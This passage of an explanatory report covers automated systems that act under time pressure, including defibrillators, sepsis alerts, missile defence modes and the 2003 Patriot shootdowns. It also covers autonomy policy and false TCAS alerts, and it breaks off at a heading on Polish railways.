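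The APPRAISE ATP trial (Schuger and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether pacing is worth keeping when the device already waits before treating. About 2,600 patients had devices with modern settings that either tried pacing before shocks or gave only shocks. Pacing reduced the risk of a first shock by 28% and did not increase deaths. The harm in MADIT-RIT, if there was any, may therefore have come from pacing too early and too often rather than from pacing itself.

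Doctors have changed their practice. A 2015 international consensus statement recommended that devices wait 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 heartbeats, before completing detection. European guidelines from 2022 recommend the same wait. They also recommend no treatment below 188 beats a minute for patients who have never had a dangerous rhythm. Patients who have already had a slower dangerous rhythm may need a lower limit.

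Longer waits also carry a risk. Thøgersen and colleagues (2017) described patients whose devices failed to treat ventricular fibrillation even though their settings followed general recommendations. The signal in fibrillation is weak and irregular, and a device that misses some of the beats may never count enough of them to start treatment. In response, the 2019 update to the consensus statement gave separate settings for each manufacturer's devices, because the same number of seconds can have different effects in different detection software.

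### Warnings with hours to spare

On hospital wards, patients often get worse over many hours. *Early-warning scores* combine measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure into a number that indicates how likely a patient is to get worse. The best-known example is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a fixed scoring table. Newer scores come from learned models that also use laboratory results and medical records. None of these scores triggers treatment automatically, and when staff have hours to respond, lack of time doesn't justify changing that.

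*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that learned models have detected sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, 4 to 12 hours before clinicians did. Treatment may not start that much earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial in an American emergency department where patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours with a learned alert and 3.0 hours without it, a gain of about 42 minutes. There is less time to predict sepsis in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it on a ward, but staff also have to see the alert, believe it, examine the patient and order the drug.

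In a trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when a machine-learning alert was used, compared with about 60% when it was not, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*.

#### Whether staff respond

Staff have good reason to doubt some alerts. When outside researchers tested the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At that rate, a doctor would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. But learned models aren't necessarily worse than older scores. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of six studies in which staff using statistical or learned models had to assess 4.9 patients to find one true case, compared with 7.1 for staff using older scores.

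Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert system used in five American hospitals, and confirmed 38% of the ones they evaluated. In-hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. But the study was not randomised, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster when the diagnosis was obvious or the ward was quiet.

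Hospitals also try to limit the number of alerts. At Duke University's hospitals, a model recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff if it is above a threshold. The system then sends no pages about that patient for six hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. This reduces alarm fatigue, but if staff dismiss the first page and the patient gets worse an hour later, the system won't page them again until the six hours are over.

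Hospitals can also send the alert to someone who has time for it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, notifies its rapid response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse. The group first adjusted the score because it was too sensitive, and reserved red alerts for scores of 60 or higher.

#### Whether patients do better

The best recent evidence comes from CONCERN, a learned model that uses the frequency and timing of nurses' checks on a patient to give the whole care team an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Nurses check a patient more often when something worries them, even before the vital signs change. CONCERN's developers report that it can identify patients at risk up to 42 hours earlier than other systems.

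In the trial, published in 2025, researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients, NEJM Journal Watch reports. Patients also left hospital sooner. The model depends on nurses continuing to use their own judgment, and it would lose the information that makes it useful if they began to check patients only when the score was high.

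In July 2026, RWJBarnabas reported that deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients in its 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with a learned score recalculated every 15 minutes, according to *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* in Becker's Hospital Review. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower. The hospitals had also trained staff and changed how the response team worked. In *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, from Rutgers Health, the researchers credit "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm alone.

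Taj and colleagues found only nine studies in general hospital medicine that gave clinicians a machine-learning system and compared the results with ordinary care. Their review does not include CONCERN. Care consistently became faster or more thorough in the studies of sepsis and heart disease. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of them were not randomised. The only trial of a large language model tested it as a diagnostic aid for doctors and found no improvement in their reasoning.

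The benefit may not require a learned model. In a Saudi trial (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) with 60,055 ward patients, an electronic alert based on a simple fixed score for sepsis reduced the risk of death within 90 days by 15%. This trial and CONCERN both suggest that patients do better when somebody responds to a warning, but neither measures how much a learned model improves on a simple one.

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) compared a learned model with NEWS, a simple score, using past records of more than 2 million hospital encounters in Denmark. The model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did, but 78.1 more per 10,000 among patients whose NEWS was already 7 or higher. Hospitals could therefore use a simple score for most patients and the learned model for those already at high risk, which would also mean fewer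 alerts. No trial has yet shown that this saves lives.

### What regulators let devices do alone

American and European regulators allow several kinds of devices to treat a patient without a clinician approving each treatment. A doctor still prescribes the device, and the doctor or manufacturer sets its limits in advance.

| Device | What it may do alone | Can the wearer stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump with predictive suspension | Stop and restart insulin | Yes |
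| Automated insulin pump | Also increase insulin, within limits | Yes |
| Wearable defibrillator | Give a shock | Yes, while conscious |
| Implanted defibrillator | Pace the heart or give a shock | No |
| Sepsis or deterioration score | Alert staff | Not applicable |

The devices in the table that give treatment mostly follow fixed rules or control formulas, although some pumps adapt to the wearer's past insulin needs. Learned models are common only in the last row. Public defibrillators also analyse the heart rhythm themselves. Fully automatic defibrillators then give the shock, while semi-automatic ones rely on a bystander to press the button. The bystander can check that nobody is touching the patient but can't judge the rhythm.

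European law puts devices that diagnose and treat in a closed loop, including automatic defibrillators, in its highest risk class. The FDA also requires its strictest form of approval for defibrillators, but since 2019 it has allowed a less demanding route for software that controls insulin pumps. That route still requires evidence that the software responds safely to sensor errors and lost connections.

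Software that only gives advice can also come under regulation because its users lack time. American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that clinicians who must decide urgently may not have time for that review and are more likely to accept the software's output. It therefore treated software for time-critical decisions as a medical device, even if a clinician has to approve every action.

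## Engagement modes in missile defence

A missile defence crew, like a clinician with an urgent alert, has little time to check the action a machine recommends. A missile flying at 800 metres per second arrives 31 seconds after a radar first detects it at 25 km. In that time the crew must confirm that the echo is a real object, identify it, decide whether to fire and get an interceptor to it.

In an invented example, the radar takes 4 seconds to confirm the track, the launcher takes 2 seconds to fire after the order, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second. The defenders want to hit the missile at least 5 km away. The missile reaches that distance 25 seconds after detection and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so the order must come within 18 seconds of detection. Confirming the track takes 4 of those seconds, which leaves 14 for identification and decision. The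 hypothetical operator from the section on response times, with a median of 10 seconds and a *σ* of 0.6, would be late in 29% of cases.

The defenders also have no time to fire again after a miss. If they needed 3 seconds to see that the first interceptor had missed, they would have to order the first shot at the moment of detection to leave time for a second. They therefore have to fire two interceptors together or rely on one.

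A radar 15 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 25 km away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from more than 200 km and give almost five minutes' warning. Defenders are therefore short of time partly because they lack sensors that can detect the missile earlier.

### Patriot: approval or veto

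The US Army has used Patriot against aircraft since 1984 and, after upgrades, against short-range ballistic missiles. Its operators sit in a control station and see each object as a symbol on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two engagement modes. Hawley had by then worked on air defence as a psychologist for more than 35 years, most recently at the Army's research laboratory.

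In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies the object and prepares the shot, but fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. The two modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, so automatic mode gives the operator a time-limited veto. In either mode, the operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. In the example above, the flight lasts 5 seconds, and the same operator would be too late to abort in 88% of cases.

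Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence what the computer does. An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A computer could reasonably do that job alone, but Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where objects are far easier to mistake for one another.

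The Army initially told units not to use automatic mode. But when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to it because the engagements were too fast for people to take part in each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war confident in the system. It then cut crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of this approach, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later said that it had "predicted everything that happened".

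### Aegis and Phalanx: rules set beforehand

Aegis, which links a warship's radars and weapons, gives its crew finer control. Inagaki's three modes, described earlier, range from full operator control to firing without intervention. Crews also write *doctrine statements*, which are rules for how the system treats objects with particular characteristics, according to former Pentagon official Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*. An invented example is a rule to engage anything that approaches from the north below 30 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, without a friendly identification signal. The captain approves the rules and decides when to activate them. While they are active in the most automatic mode, Aegis can fire at a matching object without a further order, but the crew can still stop it.

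A captain can write a rule that gives the machine authority over fast, low missiles but leaves decisions about aircraft to the captain. The captain exercises judgment when wording the rule, so if the rule is too broad, the machine repeats the same mistake with every object that fits it.

Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a radar-guided gun with an effective range of about 1.5 km. A missile at 800 metres per second covers that distance in less than 2 seconds, and one at 280 metres per second takes about 5. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for targets, evaluates them, fires and checks the result by itself. In manual mode, it finds and tracks the target, but an operator has to fire the gun. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship.

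Phalanx classifies an object mainly by its speed and course, without checking for an identification signal. This works as long as the crew keep friendly aircraft away from the gun. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. The aircraft's crew ejected safely.

All three systems use programmed rules rather than a learned model to control engagements, although developers have long looked to AI to help recognise targets.

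### Permission that outlasts the threat

When a captain activates a doctrine statement or a battery crew switches to automatic, the decision applies to every object that fits the rules until somebody reverses it. Commanders usually limit this permission to an area and a period. If they set the limits too wide, or nobody switches the mode off, the machine keeps its authority after the reason for granting it has passed.

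The risk of a false activation grows with every friendly aircraft that passes while the battery is in automatic mode. Suppose a battery in this mode wrongly fires at one friendly flight in 20,000, and 30 pass every hour. If the commander allows automatic fire only for the 20 minutes in which an attack is likely, ten flights pass and the chance of firing at one is 0.05%. If the battery stays in automatic for six hours, the chance is 0.9%, with no extra protection against the expected attack.

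Making permission for the automatic mode expire unless someone renews it would limit this risk, because a distracted crew would lose the mode instead of leaving it on. But the permission might expire just before a missile arrives. A warning a few minutes before expiry would help, though it would add another alarm to a room that may already have too many.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On the screen, it appeared to be flying straight at the battery. The equipment sent the aircraft an identification request and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and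 navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists several failures that had to coincide:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered models from all over the world and not just those that Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
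- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than the ten-second veto mentioned earlier, perhaps because the ten seconds cover only the final step. The operator with a median response time of 10 seconds would almost never need a full minute, so lack of time is a weak explanation for this accident. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they lacked the information that would have shown it was wrong. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

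The Ministry of Defence did not say which mode the battery was in. It said the crew launched the missile, which suggests a person approved the shot, but that person was relying on the computer's classification. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found no negligence because the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

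#### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Commanders responded by improvising a safeguard. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so nothing prevented firing once a launcher was ready, and the first one available fired. With no missile there, the interceptor's own seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

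The safeguard had made the launcher setting the actual decision to fire, but the setting kept its old name. An officer could therefore give up the veto while believing that they were only preparing to use it.

Hawley's two accounts of this accident differ slightly. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his later account, the track was never the aircraft, which would mean that the crew couldn't have recognised the F/A-18 however carefully they examined the track. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

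An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

#### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

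In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Patriot shot down only one aircraft per 20,500 sorties, but because real missiles were so rare, two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The collision warnings that Parasuraman and Hancock studied have the same problem because real collisions are rare.

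Nine of the 11 engagements were correct, which is also well above the 50% needed to justify an action that does as much harm when wrong as it prevents when right. However, all nine were against ballistic missiles, and the only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case proves little about a category, but it suggests that the Army should have judged each category separately before letting crews trust them all.

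The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

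### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, first responded to the second shootdown by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every shot then needed its specific approval, and a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get approval. Patriot fired no more missiles in the war, and Hawley considers it luck that no more Iraqi missiles came. In 2017, the Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot.

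The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army added checks to the firing decision and accepted that the system could be wrong. It taught crews to question a classification, using scenarios like those of 2003, and revised Patriot's software. The British inquiry led to a recommendation that all aircrews check their identification equipment with a controller after take-off, which could have exposed the Tornado's fault. The United States and its allies have since moved to a newer encrypted identification signal, and the Army has begun to connect Patriot to other radars through a new command network.

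Hawley was not satisfied with the training. By 2017, courses had not become much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

The general who had asked for Hawley's study described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that any training can make people reliable at that job. Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because nobody in the crew can tell when to overrule it. But Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode. In an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insisted on approving each shot could let some of the missiles through.

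### USS Vincennes: a human decision

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain ordered two missiles fired, which destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

The automation had not chosen the target. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But some of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one operator had read a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. The ship radioed several warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots could not hear.

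According to the Navy's investigation, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, more than three times as long as the crew that fired on the Tornado had. But he was also directing a gun battle, and the investigators thought stress and fixation on an expected attack had distorted how the crew read their data. The displays made the data harder to interpret because they gave the aircraft's altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether it was climbing.

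| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Patriot | Patriot | Aegis |
| What the crew thought it was | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | F-14 fighter |
| Where the error began | Computer's classification | False radar track | Crew's reading of the data |
| What led to the shot | Crew launched | Launchers made ready in automatic mode | Captain's order |
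| Deaths | 2 | 1 | 290 |

The table gives reason not to treat human approval as a safeguard by itself. A doctrine statement for anti-ship missiles, which fly low and fast, would probably not have matched a climbing airliner. In 2003, by contrast, people with more information and less trust in the machine could have corrected it.

### Navy and Army practice

Scharre attributes much of the difference between Aegis and Patriot to the people who run them. Aegis crews choose among several modes, write their own rules and practise with them, so they have to think about what the machine will do. In 2003, the Army told Patriot crews to trust a system that offered them few choices. Hawley lists nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks among the organisations that manage danger unusually well, and says Patriot units do not meet that standard.

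The Navy does better in this comparison, but that doesn't show that its method prevents such accidents. Aegis ships often operate in open sea, where fewer friendly aircraft pass than flew over Kuwait in 2003. In December 2024, after the Navy had had 36 years to learn from the Vincennes, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea when its crew mistook returning fighters for incoming missiles. Both aviators ejected.

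### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

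Missile defence is largely exempt from that senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack objects, not people, in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must be defending occupied installations, vehicles or ships. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for the usual decision process, and a saturation attack involves too many weapons for that process to handle, but the policy sets no threshold in seconds or missiles. An official must document that a system qualifies, so whether senior officials review it depends on that official's view of what is urgent.

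Before 2023, the Department of Defense used almost the same phrase, but only for static defence of manned installations and onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the place it protects. It also added a separate exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This exemption does not require the attack to be time-critical, so neither a shortage of time nor a threat to human life explains the lighter review.

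Exempt weapons must still meet the other requirements, two of which are relevant to the events of 2003. The controls must clearly indicate which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, a requirement that "Bring your launchers to ready" would not have met. Engagements must also stay within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, the weapon must stop or ask the operator. This requirement limits each engagement but does not make a standing permission expire.

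A system that moves to a substantially different environment needs a new senior review, which the Army would have needed when it used Safeguard's logic for Patriot. But a system that qualifies for the missile defence exemption avoids that review too. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the policy itself lists many ways autonomous weapons can fail, including software errors, jamming and decoys.

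#### Revisions in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That put the deadline at 3 September. Until a revision takes effect, the 2023 wording applies.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk to American and allied forces from a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect them if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. This worry is practical as well as ethical, because training and testing had failed to expose or correct Patriot's weaknesses before 2003.

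Congress may also put parts of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. Such a database could have helped the Army act on the close calls of 1991. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and the administration had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee testing.

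#### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, where and how long they operate, and the situations in which people use them, for example by allowing their use only where no civilians are present. Operators would also have to be able to intervene in time.

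Both texts could permit a ship to defend itself automatically against missiles, but on different grounds. The American exemption is based on the urgency of the attack, and the Red Cross proposal on the place and the target. The Red Cross's suggested limit on use near civilians would have made automatic fire hard to justify in the Gulf in 1988, where airliners crossed every day, however little time a captain had. The proposal would have helped less in Kuwait in 2003, because the aircraft at risk were military.

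### Golden Dome and other programmes in 2026

Golden Dome is a planned defence of the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. President Trump ordered work on it in January 2025. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile in its *boost phase*, while its engines are still burning.

A boost-phase shot leaves very little time to decide. In an invented but plausible example, a long-range missile burns for 180 seconds. Satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and estimate its path, and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it, which leaves 15 seconds to identify it and decide. Putting more interceptors in orbit would place one closer to the launch and allow more time for the decision, but at considerable cost.

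The order that created the programme contains no rule on who or what may authorise a shot. In its main contract for the work, the Missile Defense Agency asks companies to use AI and machine learning where applicable. General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, has made the software that connects sensors and weapons an early priority. These documents and statements show that the Pentagon intends to use learned models somewhere in the system, but not that a learned model will decide when to fire. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic nevertheless argued in 2026 about a hypothetical missile attack that would leave 90 seconds to respond.

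Identification would again matter as much as speed. More than 300 rockets a year now carry satellites towards orbit, and no country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at another. Most satellite launches come from known sites at announced times, so the system would rarely have to identify a rocket by its heat alone. But destroying another nuclear power's satellite launcher could start a war.

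An orbital interceptor probably would not qualify for the exemption from senior review in Directive 3000.09, since hitting a rocket over another country is hard to describe as local defence. If an operator had to approve the target, the weapon would avoid the review by counting as semi-autonomous instead. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system in its own right. That system would include software that ranks or discards targets before a person sees them, which can determine the outcome even if a person presses the button.

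Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the Pentagon is trying to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons after a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases. A small drone is slower than any missile. One detected by radar 3 km away and flying at 30 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds, which is enough time for a person to decide. A swarm could overwhelm the same operator, and the case for automation would then rest more on workload than on speed.

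### Why holding fire is not a safe state

Unlike a train driver, a missile defence crew has no safe state to fall back on, because the people it is defending may die if it holds fire.

In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired, and its Phalanx was on standby. Fourteen months later, the Vincennes fired in the same waters, and its captain knew what had happened to the Stark. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's clock had drifted by about a third of a second after running continuously for 100 hours, so the computer searched for the missile in the wrong place.

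In the threshold worked out earlier, *C*/(*C* + *L*), *C* can be the number of deaths from a mistaken shot and *L* the number from an unanswered attack.

For the Vincennes, with 290 people on the airliner and an attack as deadly as the one on the Stark, which killed 37, the threshold is 290/327, or 89%. For a battery that might kill the two crew of a Tornado by firing, or lose five people to an anti-radiation missile by holding fire, it is 2/7, or 29%. The same doubtful track can therefore justify firing in military airspace but not on an airline route. The calculation includes only immediate deaths, and leaves out the consequences of pilots losing trust in their own air defences or of killing another country's people.

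Commanders can lower the chance of a wrong shot before an engagement begins, without asking the crew to hold fire for longer. They can give returning aircraft a safe corridor, as the Defense Science Board recommended. They can also keep airliners away from a battle, move a ship out of range, or connect the battery to more sensors.

Institutions can also influence the decision through what they record. In a memo of November 2026, according to Vincent, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". This draws attention to a risk that approval procedures tend to hide. But the log would also need to record each time a counter-drone weapon endangered a friendly or civilian aircraft, because otherwise commanders will see only the evidence for firing sooner.

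## False emergencies from faulty or forged signals

A machine that acts on time to impact needs an object's distance and approach speed, and often its identity. If any of these is wrong, the machine may act when there is no danger, or leave the decision with a person who hasn't noticed a real danger. The same false input produces the same result whether it comes from a broken sensor or a forged signal.

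Closing speed is especially sensitive to measurement errors when a system calculates it from successive distances. Suppose a car follows another at a constant 30 metres and measures the gap every 0.1 seconds. If one reading is 2 metres too short, the closing speed appears to be 20 metres per second and the time to impact 1.4 seconds. That is just inside the 1.45-second threshold of the earlier braking example, so the car would brake hard although nothing had changed. If it compared readings half a second apart, the same error would give a time to impact of 7 seconds, and the car would not brake. But in a real emergency, a car at 72 km/h would travel another 8 metres during the extra 0.4 seconds.

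A wrong identity changes which rule applies. In the Tornado shootdown, the fatal error concerned what the aircraft was, not where it was.

### The Washington alerts of March 2025

On 1 March 2025, a month after the collision over the Potomac, crews landing at Reagan National Airport began getting TCAS alerts about an aircraft that wasn't there. One crew told the controller that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). The tower had no such aircraft on radar, and no crew saw one.

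House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), citing an FAA briefing, reported ten manoeuvre advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) used radio recordings and flight data to reconstruct three hours of alerts on 1 March, and found that eight aircraft received manoeuvre advisories and two received only traffic advisories. The totals of ten and eight may differ because the first counts advisories and the second counts aircraft, or because they cover different periods.

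The crews received advisories to descend. Two crews reported being at around 1,200 feet, barely above the height at which TCAS II stops issuing descend advisories. If regulators lower the altitude limits, as the NTSB wants, a false signal could make crews manoeuvre even closer to the ground.

The FAA traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the US Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. According to the House letter, the FAA had approved the system for particular frequencies, with filters to prevent interference. It found that the Secret Service had used the system outside those limits and without telling the FAA. *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* (Funk, 2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blamed tests by the Secret Service and the Navy. The FAA's acting head confirmed Cruz's account at a Senate hearing, according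 to FlightGlobal.

The Secret Service denied it, telling FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day. This denial covers only testing. The House Democrats also asked whether the agency had been responding to a possible real drone, and if it had, the denial and the FAA's technical finding could both be true. Longo and colleagues think the data point to a transmitter on the ground that imitated an aircraft, which they consider consistent with the counter-drone account.

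CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, had already issued an advisory about two flaws in TCAS II on 21 January. It described both as exploitable in a laboratory. The first could let an attacker turn off manoeuvre advisories, and newer equipment fixes it, according to *CVE-2024-11166*, an entry in OpenCVE's database of security flaws. The second allows false aircraft to appear, and the advisory offered no remedy for it.

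### How pilots respond to repeated false alerts

In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues put 30 airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them false signals from three systems, one per flight. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks but not which kind to expect or when.

On one flight, TCAS repeatedly warned of aircraft that didn't exist. The pilots put up with an average of four or five manoeuvre advisories before most reduced the system to traffic advisories only. By the end, 15 had left it in that mode, 11 had switched it to standby, which gives no warnings, and four still had it fully on. Three of those four suspected the alerts were false but thought it riskier to reduce the system. The fourth didn't know the reduced mode existed. Two pilots turned back to the airport they had left.

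On another flight, the ground-proximity system issued a pull-up warning shortly before landing, although the pilots were at a safe height. Twenty of the 30 abandoned the landing, and many said afterwards that they had done so automatically. When the warning recurred on the second approach, only one of the 20 abandoned the landing again, while eight landed and 11 switched the warning off. One more pilot switched it off on another approach.

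Smith and colleagues report that pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38% of cases, which matches 23 of the 60 flights with false collision or ground warnings. The attack on the third system, a radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway, led 26 pilots to abandon their first landing. Because the error was gradual and hard to notice, they did so late, at an average height of 930 feet and with little more than a minute left before touchdown.

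The first false alarm causes a manoeuvre, while later ones mostly leave the pilots without protection. None of the 12 pilots who switched off the ground warning would have trusted it later in the same flight, even with a real hillside ahead.

Real crews may not give up on a system as quickly as the pilots in the study did. Each pilot flew without a real co-pilot, on controls that only partly resembled an Airbus, and expected an attack of some kind. A crew with no such expectation might follow the advisories for longer. However, all 30 pilots said they would have responded to the collision alerts the same way in a real aircraft.

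### How often false collision alerts could work

In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) estimated how often an attacker could cause the false alerts that the simulator study assumed. They ran the published ACAS X software on 6,000 recorded flights near six airports in Europe and the United States. A false aircraft produced a manoeuvre advisory in 2,640 of them (44%). Among flights that stayed within a band of lower altitudes, the share was 79%. The average deviation from the original path was 590 feet. Aircraft circling while they wait to land are usually 1,000 feet apart vertically, so a deviation of that size could set off real alerts in the aircraft above or below.

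These percentages are for a well-equipped attacker already in place near the airport. For each flight, the researchers searched for the false aircraft with the greatest effect and used that result, so a less skilled attacker would do worse. They also didn't model pilots who doubt an advisory. Since many pilots don't follow advisories promptly, real deviations would often be smaller. Poor compliance gives some protection against false alerts, but it also weakens protection against real collisions.

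The researchers thought such an attack was unlikely to cause a mid-air collision, because the attacker can't steer the aircraft at will. They were more worried about crews turning the system off and controllers having to rearrange busy airspace without warning.

### Emergency stops on Polish railways

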